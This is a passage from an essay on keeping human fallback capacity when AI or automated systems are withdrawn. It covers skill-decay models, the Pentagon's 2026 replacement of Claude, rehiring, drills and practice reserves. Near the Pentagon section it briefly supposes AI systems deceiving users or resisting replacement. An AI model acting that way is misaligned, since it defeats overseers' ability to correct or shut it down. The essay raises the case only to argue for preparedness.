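The test scores come from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. On Park and colleagues' scale, the OECD's average mathematics score in 2003 corresponds to a skill of 0.64. A child who went from zero skill to 0.64 in ten years of school, without delegating any work, would need a learning rate of about 0.5 a year. This rate is a useful fast case to compare with their slow one.

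| Learning rate | Time from no skill to half | Time to nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.013 a year (fitted to PISA scores) | About 350 years | About 520 years |
| 0.5 a year (implied by ten years of school) | About 9 years | About 13 years |

The slow rate may describe how national averages drift, but it cannot describe how people learn, since a child would take centuries to reach half of full skill in mathematics. The same fit gives a forgetting rate of 0.004 a year. At that rate, people who delegated everything would take about 173 years to lose half their skill. Combining this slow relearning with the fast forgetting found in other studies would be inconsistent.

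The fast rate assumes that teachers and textbooks are available, as in schools. Adults who once had a skill might relearn it faster, and people with nobody to teach them would probably take longer. The Finnish accountants were clearly improving after about two years, but they had kept some of their skill and had plenty of help.

### Where the numbers come from

Park and colleagues say they calibrated the model, meaning that they set its rates from evidence, in four fields:

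| Field | Loss of skill | Period | Forgetting rate, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Finding one's way (GPS users) | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Park and colleagues calculated each field's forgetting rate from a single observed loss. A curve with one adjustable number can always be fitted to one point, so the perfect match is no evidence for the shape of the curve, as they acknowledge. None of the four cases tests whether there is a threshold or whether people recover slowly.

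Some of the losses could also have causes other than forgetting. The 17% comes from comparing students who had used an AI chatbot with classmates who had not, so the chatbot users may have learned less to begin with. The Polish colonoscopy study behind the 21% could not separate lost skill from other changes at the clinics.

For navigation, Park and colleagues converted a correlation between GPS use and declining spatial memory into a 30% loss of skill. But a correlation measures how consistently two things vary together, so it doesn't show how large the decline was. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) retested only 13 people after three years and described that sample as small.

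The pilot figure has a similar problem. Park and colleagues report that 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness, and treat this as a 38% loss of skill. But the share of pilots who fail a test can be very different from the amount of skill lost. Suppose every pilot's score falls from 72 to 68 on a test with a pass mark of 70. The failure rate rises from zero to 100%, but scores fall by less than 6%.

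Their source for the figure is *Thoughts in flight*, a study in which 18 pilots flew a simulator while researchers asked what they were thinking about. A related study, *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, tested flying skills more directly and found that pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Averaging the two kinds of skill into one number would hide which part of the fallback needed work.

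### Did the internet lower school test scores?

Park and colleagues rely most on the PISA results, because these include 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They set *D* to the share of each country's population that was online. Since 97% of Swedes were online in 2022, this value implies that Swedish pupils delegated 97% of their mathematics, although most of them presumably still did their schoolwork.

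The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores with what Park and colleagues count as three parameters. Their count leaves out the starting score that a model of change needs for each country, even though scores differ far more between countries than within one country over time. They prefer their model to simpler ones on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. Their model scores 521, against 541 and 547 for two rivals that do count a starting score for each country. Adding 15 parameters for the starting scores would raise its result by about 69, to 590, which is worse than either rival.

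Other things changed while scores were falling. The OECD average in mathematics dropped from 500 to 472 between 2003 and 2022, and 17 points of that drop came after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic. Park and colleagues reply that the decline began before the pandemic and was steeper in countries with more internet use, but they accept that their analysis cannot establish the cause.

Reading and mathematics scores fell sharply again in PISA's 2025 results, published in September 2026. Downes (2026), in *PISA 2025*, notes that the OECD mentioned social and economic factors, digital distraction and AI in its announcement. *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026), from Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, also blames a shortage of teachers. AI may well have contributed, but a further fall does not show which explanation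 is right.

Even a convincing link between internet use and scores would not test the main claim. Park and colleagues treated internet use as an external input to the skill equation and did not use the delegation equation, without which the model has no second stable state and no threshold.

### Teachers, documents and the harm done meanwhile

The model represents teachers, manuals and old case files only through *e*, which is constant. Park and colleagues suggest that training programmes, documents and apprenticeships could keep *e* above 0.10. At 0.25, people starting from nothing would reach half of full skill in about 1.4/*a*, less than a third of the time needed at 0.01. In practice, *e* might shrink during long delegation, as retired experts die and file formats become unreadable.

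Average skill also doesn't show who has the skill. An average of 0.1 could mean that everyone is nearly helpless, or that there is one expert for every nine people who know nothing. In the second case, the experts could start teaching immediately. Lambiotte found that two populations with the same average skill and the same use of AI could end in opposite states, depending on who held the skill. In one set of simulations, skill held by someone still working without AI contributed about three times as much to a return as the same skill held by an AI user.

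An organisation's ability to take back a task depends not only on skill but also on the number of staff, their legal authority and the volume of work, which the equations leave out. Frimpong adds that people may have lost confidence in human judgement by the time the system is switched off. Employers can make reversal easier by keeping people in practice, a choice that Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) build into their own model in *Managing the Human Fallback*.

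The model's most serious omission is the harm done while people relearn. If output is proportional to skill, the work lost over the whole recovery from zero equals about 4.6/*a* years of full output, or about nine years at the fast learning rate of 0.5 a year. A museum could survive losing that much work on its catalogue, but a country could not go without nine years' worth of air traffic control or wage payments, even if it were certain that its people would eventually relearn the job. It would need something else to do the work in the meantime.

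## Can another system or a rebuilt workforce take the fallback's place?

Premise 3 of the fallback reply is that nothing can replace the old fallback once it is gone, whether another automated system or a newly trained workforce.

Another automated system is faster than people. It may handle as many cases per hour as the one it replaces, so the throughput ratio can be close to 1 as soon as it is running. Nobody has to be rehired or retrained to do the work by hand. Canada took this approach when it picked Dayforce to replace its Phoenix payroll system. But the new system may have the same fault as the old one, and people are no closer to being able to do the work themselves.

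### The order to stop using Claude

The US government attempted such a replacement in 2026. Its defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, and Claude was long the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, but Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

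On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology but allowed a six-month phase-out, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Defence secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nextgov pointed out that Hegseth did not explain why such a risk could stay on classified networks for another six months.

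The Pentagon probably could not yet manage without Claude. It was using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran, and its chief AI officer said in March that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A Pentagon memo that month gave military offices 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products. CBS News reported that they could apply for an exemption only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists". For critical work, then, the Pentagon was prepared to let an office keep a system it considered dangerous if the office had no fallback.

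A replacement for Claude was available within hours of the blacklisting, when OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks. A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude there, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping one model for another was simple. Changing everything people had built around the model was the slow part.

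Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and target selection, used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of it. The head of one contractor told Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff delayed the switch because they preferred Claude or expected the dispute to end. Others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, which one official called wasteful. A little manual capacity had therefore survived.

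Contractors had trouble even finding everywhere they used Claude, because it could be inside software they had bought from somebody else. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long.

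Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the change, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by 5 October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a Spanish version of a BBC report. The removal took about seven months, longer than Trump had ordered but much shorter than the contractor had estimated.

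Civilian agencies reversed course much sooner. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, dropped Anthropic on the day of Trump's order and made its models available again after a court suspended the order on 26 March.

The Pentagon may yet have to decide whether to bring Claude back, because the legal dispute continues. In August a federal court in California ruled that the order and one designation of Anthropic as a risk were unlawful, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's ban under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. The full court will probably agree, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.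 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

### A change of supplier, with more AI than before

The Pentagon's experience is good evidence against premise 3 when the problem is a single product. In the middle of a war, it replaced an AI system that its staff liked, mostly with other AI systems. Competing companies had already built these substitutes, so the Pentagon did not need to maintain its own fallback.

It was not a very demanding test, though. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent that acts by itself. Claude summarised information and could not launch weapons. Replacing a system that carried out long tasks without supervision would probably have taken more work.

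It is also unclear how well the replacements perform. Michael said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either, but Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, had a strong motive to call the change a success. In March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A new model also makes different mistakes, and Lauren Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's errors and miss those of its successor, at least at first.

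The Pentagon did not reduce its overall reliance on AI. Michael told reporters that the mistake had been to rely on one model and the remedy was to have several. In March, Fortune (2026) had quoted him recalling the leadership's alarm at being so dependent on one provider "without another alternative". Having several suppliers solves that problem. But delegation was growing in one office while the Pentagon removed Claude. Another official told Vincent that staff there could no longer bring in work unless they had run it through AI at least once.

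### What if the replacement has the same flaw?

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms and said it did not trust the company. Other companies could offer different terms, although OpenAI soon added limits on surveillance after a backlash. Changing supplier would have helped much less with a technical fault that many AI models share.

The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court noted that language models in general can behave in ways their developers did not intend, especially with little supervision. If the Pentagon had withdrawn Claude for that reason, it would have had equal reason to distrust the language models that replaced it.

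A second supplier helps more if its faults are independent of the first's. In an invented example, three AI models each have a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and an agency discovers that the one it uses is flawed.

| Source of the flaws | Chance that both alternatives are flawed too |
|---|---|
| Each model's flaws arise separately | 1% |
| Half of each model's risk comes from a cause common to all three | About 50% |

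If the models' failures have a common cause, adding more models would hardly help, because the same cause would affect those too. AI companies train their models on overlapping data with similar methods, so the models probably share some flaws, but nobody knows what proportion of flaws are shared.

Older technology has had the same problem. The backup for Britain's flight-planning software failed on the same flight plan as the original because it ran the same program. A flawed substitute can still work temporarily if its flaw is less urgent. In 2006, some Dutch districts borrowed voting machines that were also flawed, but used them for an election three weeks away.

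### Going back to an earlier version

An earlier version of the same system may be the best substitute if an update introduced the fault. Staff already know how to use it, and it probably still works with the connected software. It does not help if the fault was there from the start, as with Robodebt's income averaging.

Earlier versions also go out of date. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no way to switch Claude off remotely, so in principle the Pentagon could have kept the copy it had. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Their reasoning makes sense for an army whose rivals keep improving their systems. An office that sorts letters could use a two-year-old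 model for much longer, provided somebody had kept a working copy and the right to run it.

### Hiring people back

Rehiring returns the work to people, whereas changing supplier leaves it automated. Rehiring is easiest soon after the staff have left and in occupations where other employers use the same skill.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had both advantages in 2025, when it reversed job cuts it had linked to a new voice bot for answering customers' calls. The cuts were so recent that the bank could offer the same people their jobs. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had let an AI assistant take over much of its customer service and had stopped replacing staff who left. It began recruiting for the work again in 2025, after its chief executive acknowledged that the focus on cost had lowered quality.

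Neither company gave up automation. Klarna kept its assistant and added staff for customers who wanted to speak to a person, so it needed far fewer people than it would have needed to replace the assistant. Customer service is also a common job, so many people who have never worked for Klarna know how to calm an angry customer, and a new agent can learn one company's products fairly quickly.

Canada's pay advisors had much rarer skills. They knew the federal government's pay rules, which few other employers had reason to teach, and the government struggled to rehire them just months after cutting their posts. A short gap therefore does not ensure that a workforce can be rebuilt if the skill exists in only one organisation and its former staff have retired or do not want to come back.

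The number of remaining experts matters less than whether there are any. Suppose an office needs about 400 trained people, and each expert can train two newcomers a year, who can then train others. The workforce would triple every year, so an office with 45 experts left would reach 405 people in two years, and one with only five would take four years. An office with none could not start without outside help. This estimate is optimistic, since experts cannot handle cases while they are teaching, and newcomers may need more than a year before they can teach. But it suggests that a handful of experts is much more valuable for the people they could train than for the cases they handle themselves.

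### Learning the work again from books and outsiders

If nobody in an organisation can teach a skill, people may still be able to learn it from outsiders or documents. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars after satellite navigation made the skill seem unnecessary. It resumed the training in the 2010s, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites.

Celestial navigation was unusually easy to recover. Merchant sailors and yacht owners had kept practising it, and governments still published the tables of star positions it requires. Students can also check a position worked out from the stars against a satellite receiver and see the error immediately. The Navy resumed teaching while its satellite navigation still worked, so a slow start did no harm. Teaching officers the method gives the Navy people who can teach others, but it does not show that a whole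 fleet could rely on it for months.

Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, was a much harder case. When the government wanted to refurbish those warheads, most of the people who had made the material had left, and they had kept few records. Engineers rebuilt the production process and followed the old method, but at first the material was not right. They eventually discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential and that modern purification removed it. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered.

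Better records would have helped the engineers, but could not have identified an ingredient nobody knew was important. The original workers might not have known about it either, but they would have known what normal production looked like and might have noticed sooner that something had changed. The engineers also had samples of the old material to compare with their own, much as the Finnish accountants could compare their calculations with the discontinued software's results.

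Engineers relearned how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in nuclear warheads, which shows that even a rare, secret skill can be recovered after the people who practiced it have gone. The case is less reassuring for work that must continue, because the existing warheads could stay in service while the engineers experimented. Air traffic controllers, for example, could not relearn a forgotten procedure by trial and error while directing aircraft.

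### AI as a teacher

AI could make relearning faster by patiently tutoring adults who have forgotten a method and by turning thousands of old case files into exercises. In the model by Park and colleagues, recovery time is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so if AI tutors doubled the fast rate of 0.5 a year, people starting from nothing would reach half of full skill in under five years instead of about nine.

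Using AI to rebuild a workforce's manual skills assumes that people learn from the AI, which the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial mostly did not. An AI tutor would have to make students do the work themselves, and an employer would have to test them with the AI off.

People can sometimes rely on AI to teach them how to manage without it. An agency that distrusts one company's model could use another company's model as a tutor. It could also have the AI write manuals and exercises before switching it off, and ask experts to check them. A tutor is also less dangerous than a system that makes decisions, because students can test what it teaches them and a day without lessons does no harm.

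The objection is much stronger if people have stopped trusting AI models in general. People who learn from a subtly wrong manual could then repeat the fault they were supposed to correct. Experts could catch many of the errors, but a society that needs AI to teach because it has few experts also has few people to check the lessons. A navigation student can check an answer against the coastline, but someone learning to assess a complicated benefit claim may have no equally simple test.

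### When people stop trusting AI in general

Premise 3 is wrong in the ordinary case, where one product fails and competitors sell others without the same fault. Another system can take over, and people can relearn the work later if they want to. The premise is much more plausible if all leading AI models turn out to share a serious flaw, because a second model would then be no safer than the first.

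Rehiring would also be harder if every company needed customer service staff in the same month. Klarna can recruit from every other company that employs them when it alone needs more, but if all of them are hiring, higher pay will mostly move the same people between companies. Outside teachers would be in demand everywhere too.

Older software with fixed rules would be the most useful substitute in some kinds of work. It can calculate a wage or a depreciation charge without any AI, and it is unlikely to have the same faults as a language model. But fixed rules cannot summarise intelligence reports or write new code, which are the tasks organisations adopted language models to do.

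For the rest, governments could let less urgent tasks lapse and move their staff to those that must continue. They could also keep the distrusted AI running under tighter limits while people retrained, much as the Pentagon kept Claude for months after calling it a risk. That would be reasonable if the flaw caused occasional mistakes that people could catch. It would be a very bad plan if the systems were deceiving their users or resisting replacement, because the danger would last as long as the retraining did. The most important factor would then be how many people can already do the work when somebody decides to switch the AI off.

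## Keeping a fallback on purpose

Employers can partly control how many people are still able to do a task by hand when an automated system is switched off, because they can pay to keep workers in practice. Premise 4 of the fallback reply is that employers will not do this, or not enough. Airlines are the best counterexample, since American law requires their pilots to practise flying by hand even though autopilots do most of the flying. But studies show that airline pilots can perform a drill perfectly and still struggle when the same emergency comes in an unfamiliar form.

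### Five ways to keep a fallback

An organisation can reserve some cases for people, as when an office sends every fifth benefit claim to a clerk who decides it without seeing the software's answer. This protects both the clerks' skill and their number, because somebody has to do the work every day. The reserve becomes a formality if the clerks can see the answer. EDPS describes a risk tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict which suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. Managers can also undermine a reserve by filling it with easy cases, or with only the unusual ones that the software rejects, as at Swanwick.

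In a drill, staff switch the system off for a few hours or days and work by hand. Drills are good at exposing what is missing, such as the training that staff at Prestwick had never had. They also let managers measure the throughput ratio instead of guessing it. But a short drill is a poor test of how long staff can keep working by hand, and managers who want a good result can hold it on a quiet day with their best people. Canada never tested its contingency plan for the Phoenix payroll, even in a drill.

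In parallel running, the old and new methods handle the same cases and somebody compares the results. While it lasts, it protects every part of the fallback, including quality. But the organisation pays for the work twice, so managers have a strong reason to end it early. A cheaper version would keep the old method going for a small random sample of cases. Either version is worth little if staff copy the system's results or nobody looks into the differences.

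Records also need upkeep. Frimpong recommends archiving a system's outputs, decision logs and data when an organisation withdraws it. Staff who take over the work also need current written rules and case files that they can open without the old software. A manual written before the last change in benefit rates may look complete but be out of date. The simplest check is to give a clerk the manual and a real file and ask for a decision. English schools now keep mock exam papers in case the government cancels exams, but they cannot rehearse turning those papers into grades, because Ofqual will explain how to do so only if exams are cancelled.

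Legal authority is easy to keep on paper, but, as EDPS points out, it can become symbolic if the people who hold it have no practical power to depart from the system's recommendations. For instance, the external advisory group for England's A-level algorithm had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. An agency can guard against this by having named officials decide some ordinary cases by hand, so that everyone is used to treating their decisions as valid.

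### Which flying skills fade

Pilots can turn off parts of an airliner's automation separately, so researchers can test one skill at a time. The autopilot moves the controls, the flight director shows the pilot how to steer, and the flight management computer tracks the route.

For *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Even so, when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they strayed from their assigned course in only one of 48 tests and missed the assigned speed in seven.

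The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, using older radio beacons. None of them practised this on normal flights. Almost all could still tune the equipment, but only one pilot got through the whole exercise without a significant error. Four did not set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Mostly, they had lost track of where they were and what came next.

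The study could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost, because it had no earlier results for them and no comparison group. Pilots whose minds wandered more often during the simulation made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who closely follow what the computer is doing may keep their skills. But some people may simply concentrate less well, with or without a computer.

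A 1971 experiment summarised by Casner and colleagues found a similar split. After four months without flying, pilots still had most of their hand-eye skills but were significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures. American rules reflect this difference. They allow a pilot to fly by sight without passengers after a break of almost two years, but to fly on instruments only after a break of six months or less.

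The skills pilots kept best are the least like office work. Deciding a benefit claim is almost entirely a mental task, so clerks would probably need to practise it often.

### Does practice work?

There is some evidence that practice helps people keep their manual skills. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, without a flight director. Practice was a better predictor of their precision than total flying experience or time since flight school. This is a correlation, so the pilots who practised more may have differed in other ways. Long-haul crews are the main concern because they make only a few flights a month.

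Hand-eye skills may also be weaker than the 747 study suggests. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in flight, so both results could be right.

What people practise matters as much as how often they practise. In another study, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 working 747 pilots emergencies they knew from training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the study. Training had taught them what to do once they knew what was wrong, but not how to recognise it. Casner's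 advice was to vary the drills and "sometimes take them by surprise".

The 747 pilots in the navigation study also faced unannounced failures. When the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the aircraft warned of a stall, which happens when the wings lose lift. At the first stall warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added power. Seven of the 16 had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training. They did no better than the rest, though with so few pilots, only a large benefit would have shown up.

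Even a recent briefing may not be enough. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* reports that, in a surprise test, fewer than a quarter of the airline pilots strictly followed the stall recovery procedure from their briefing.

Surprise matters less in a planned withdrawal, because staff know the date. But they may still meet problems that the software had been solving without anyone noticing, like the tax allocations that the Finnish accountants forgot. A useful drill would include such problems without telling staff which ones to expect.

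### What American pilots have to do

As of July 2026, *Pilots*, a section of the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires anyone serving as an airline pilot to have satisfactorily completed a set of exercises in an advanced simulator within the previous 24 months. These include hand-flying at slow speed and through an instrument departure and arrival, coping with unreliable airspeed readings, and recovering from a full stall. Pilots must also practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months. An airline that cannot get enough simulator time can apply to use another method for up to 12 months at a time.

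The rule requires pilots to show in a test that they can perform particular tasks by a deadline, and those who do not cannot fly passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published it in November 2013, shortly before Casner and colleagues submitted their study of the 747 pilots. The pilots' poor results with false airspeed readings therefore do not show whether the new training works.

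The FAA asks for more in guidance that airlines do not have to follow. *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival. It also recommends that captains decide when to do this, taking into account the weather, traffic, tiredness and the crew's experience. The FAA warns that many hand-flying exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It suggests alternatives such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

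The guidance advises airlines not to set quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. The same caution applies to proposals that people do a fixed share of an AI system's work.

### Stopping a system and working without it

Many safeguards for automated systems, such as recall under the EU's AI Act and human oversight, let people stop or overrule a system. An organisation could have both powers and still have nobody to do the system's work after switching it off.

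A contingency plan is better than an off switch alone, but an untested plan may not work. A rule modelled on the one for pilots would require office staff to process a set number of real cases with the system off, at a minimum speed and accuracy, every year or two. An office that failed could be barred from cutting more staff until it passed.

Frimpong proposes a 13-step procedure for withdrawing AI systems and lists the evidence an auditor should expect at each step. At the seventh step, the organisation assesses staff ability by interviewing operators, reviewing the quality of their decisions and recording who can do what. This is useful, but it comes after managers have authorised the withdrawal. Elsewhere, Frimpong suggests that auditors ask, "Could staff perform the pre-AI task competently today, without the system?" An organisation should ask this every year, while the system is still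 working and there is time to train people.

Frimpong doubts that many organisations would adopt the procedure voluntarily, because they would be producing evidence against themselves. Large customers could require it in their contracts, or regulators could make it a condition of a licence. Frimpong also recommends some protection for organisations that report problems honestly, as aviation has for incident reports. Drills would need similar protection, because a manager who expects punishment for a failed drill will arrange an easy one.

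### Does 20% practice preserve most skill?

Park and colleagues offer the most precise proposal, a rule that requires people to do a fixed share of their work without AI. Their model of skill and delegation suggested that people could become dependent on capable AI. They simulated the rule with AI capability set at 0.9, on a scale where 1 is an expert's level.

| Share of work without AI | Average human skill at the end |
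|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues conclude that a 20% rule would "preserve the majority of human capability", but their figures contradict this. Skill under that rule is 0.305, which is 92% more than 0.159 but less than a third of full skill and less than two-fifths of the roughly 0.8 that the simulated people started with. Only the 40% rule leaves people above 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient.

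The long-run result may be worse. If people always delegate exactly 80% of their work, the model's skill equation eventually takes them below 0.01 at the learning and forgetting rates in the simulations. The simulated people did better, probably because Park and colleagues assumed that AI could handle only about 70% of tasks, which left people some unaided work anyway. At low skill, learning just balances forgetting when people do 37.5% of the work:

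0.05 × 37.5% = 0.03 × 62.5%

Here 0.05 is the learning rate and 0.03 the forgetting rate. Below that share, skill drains away almost completely.

But these rates were not measured in any particular job. Suppose people learn at 0.5 a year, the faster rate that ten years of school would imply, and forget at 0.002 a month, the rate Park and colleagues estimated for flying. Then 20% practice keeps skill at about 0.81. The model therefore supports a 20% rule in some jobs but not others, and identifying which requires measuring how fast people in each job learn and forget.

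An employer also does not have to spread the practice evenly. If 20 of 100 clerks do all the unaided work and nothing else, the model predicts that they will keep their full skill. The office then has 20 people who can decide claims and teach others, which is probably more useful than 100 people who can each do a third of the job.

### Letting AI send work to people

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that AI systems could help keep people skilled. A system that hands out tasks might occasionally give people work that it would otherwise give to AI. It could also track what junior staff have learned and send them tasks slightly beyond their current ability, with AI support that shrinks as they improve. Experienced staff could write down the reasons for their judgements, or list what might go wrong, so that they keep thinking.

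This idea is attractive because it would train newcomers, which a drill for existing staff would not do. But Tomašev and colleagues have not tested it, and "occasionally" may not be often enough. The AI would also choose the practice and record who can do what, so an organisation that might withdraw the system should keep its own copy of that record and test people separately.

Practising on real cases can also harm the people involved. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI support than without it. If a programme that screened 100,000 women a year had radiologists read the scans of 20,000 of them without AI, it would find about 28 fewer cancers a year, which no plausible benefit to the radiologists' skills would justify.

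The programme could avoid this by having radiologists read some images without the AI and write down their conclusions before looking at the AI's. Seeing the AI's conclusions first could sway them. EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists became significantly less accurate at reading mammograms when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Reading without the AI first would take more of the radiologists' time, but every woman would still get the benefit of the AI.

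### What a 20% reserve costs

Suppose an office has 100 clerks who each decide ten benefit claims a day, and each post costs $60,000 a year. The office automates the work and keeps ten clerks to supervise the software. It saves 90 posts, or $5.4 million a year, before paying for the software. A 20% reserve means keeping another 20 clerks to decide 200 of the 1,000 daily claims by hand. They cost $1.2 million a year, or 22% of the saving.

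Now the office has to switch the software off. The ten supervisors are out of practice and can each decide only five claims a day, while the reserve clerks work at full speed.

| | No reserve | 20% reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cost per year | $0.6 million | $1.8 million |
| Claims decided by hand per day | 50 | 250 |
| Share of daily claims | 5% | 25% |
| Backlog after 20 working days | 19,000 | 15,000 |

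The reserve lets the office decide urgent claims quickly, even though it triples staff costs and barely slows the growth of the backlog. If 200 of the daily claims come from people who have no other income, an office with the reserve can decide all of those on the day they arrive. Without it, 150 of those people join the queue every day. The office should therefore base the size of its reserve on the number of urgent cases rather than on a round percentage of all cases.

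The reserve clerks could also train replacements, but they cannot decide urgent claims while they are teaching. At the training rate assumed earlier, 30 clerks would become 90 in one year, while ten would take two years to reach the same number.

Whether the reserve is worth the money depends on how often the office is likely to need it. With a 5% chance of a withdrawal each year, the office would pay for the reserve for 20 years on average before using it, at a total cost of $24 million. If the office then processed claims by hand for a year (250 working days), the reserve would allow it to decide 50,000 claims that would otherwise have waited, at a cost of $480 per claim. Many people would think this reasonable when the claim is from a family that cannot pay its rent, but hardly anyone would when it is for a parking permit.

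The office would also have to enlarge the reserve as the number of urgent claims grew.

### Who would pay for it?

The economic objection is that a reserve wastes skilled people. A company that gives up a fifth of its savings to keep a reserve may lose business to a competitor that doesn't, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. Even without competition, the money and staff have other uses. NATS, for example, rejected a larger roster partly because of its cost.

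Reserve clerks, however, decide real claims every day, and the office can compare their decisions with the software's to find errors. If Australian officers had kept asking employers for payroll records in a random sample of Robodebt cases, they would have found many people who owed nothing. That would have given ministers good evidence in the first few months, though it might not have persuaded them to act sooner.

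Employers are also likely to spend too little on a reserve because, as in the NATS failure, other people bear much of the harm. A benefits office, for example, does not pay the rent of people whose claims it processes late. A rule that applies to every competitor deals with both problems, since nobody can undercut the others by dropping the reserve. All American airlines must train their pilots, so none gains an advantage by skipping the training. A national rule would not help against competitors abroad, who might be free to cut their staff.

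Several offices could cut the cost by sharing a reserve. This would work if only one office at a time had to switch off its system, but not if they all relied on the same AI model and had to stop using it on the same day, much as Ireland's public hospitals all lost their computers at once.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong, because airlines maintain manual flying skills and English schools keep evidence in case exams are cancelled. But conditions in both cases favour keeping a fallback, because plane crashes are very visible, pilots have an obvious interest in being able to fly, and schools were already holding mock exams. The premise is more likely to hold for a benefits office, where a reserve costs money every year and the people who would suffer without it have little influence over the budget.
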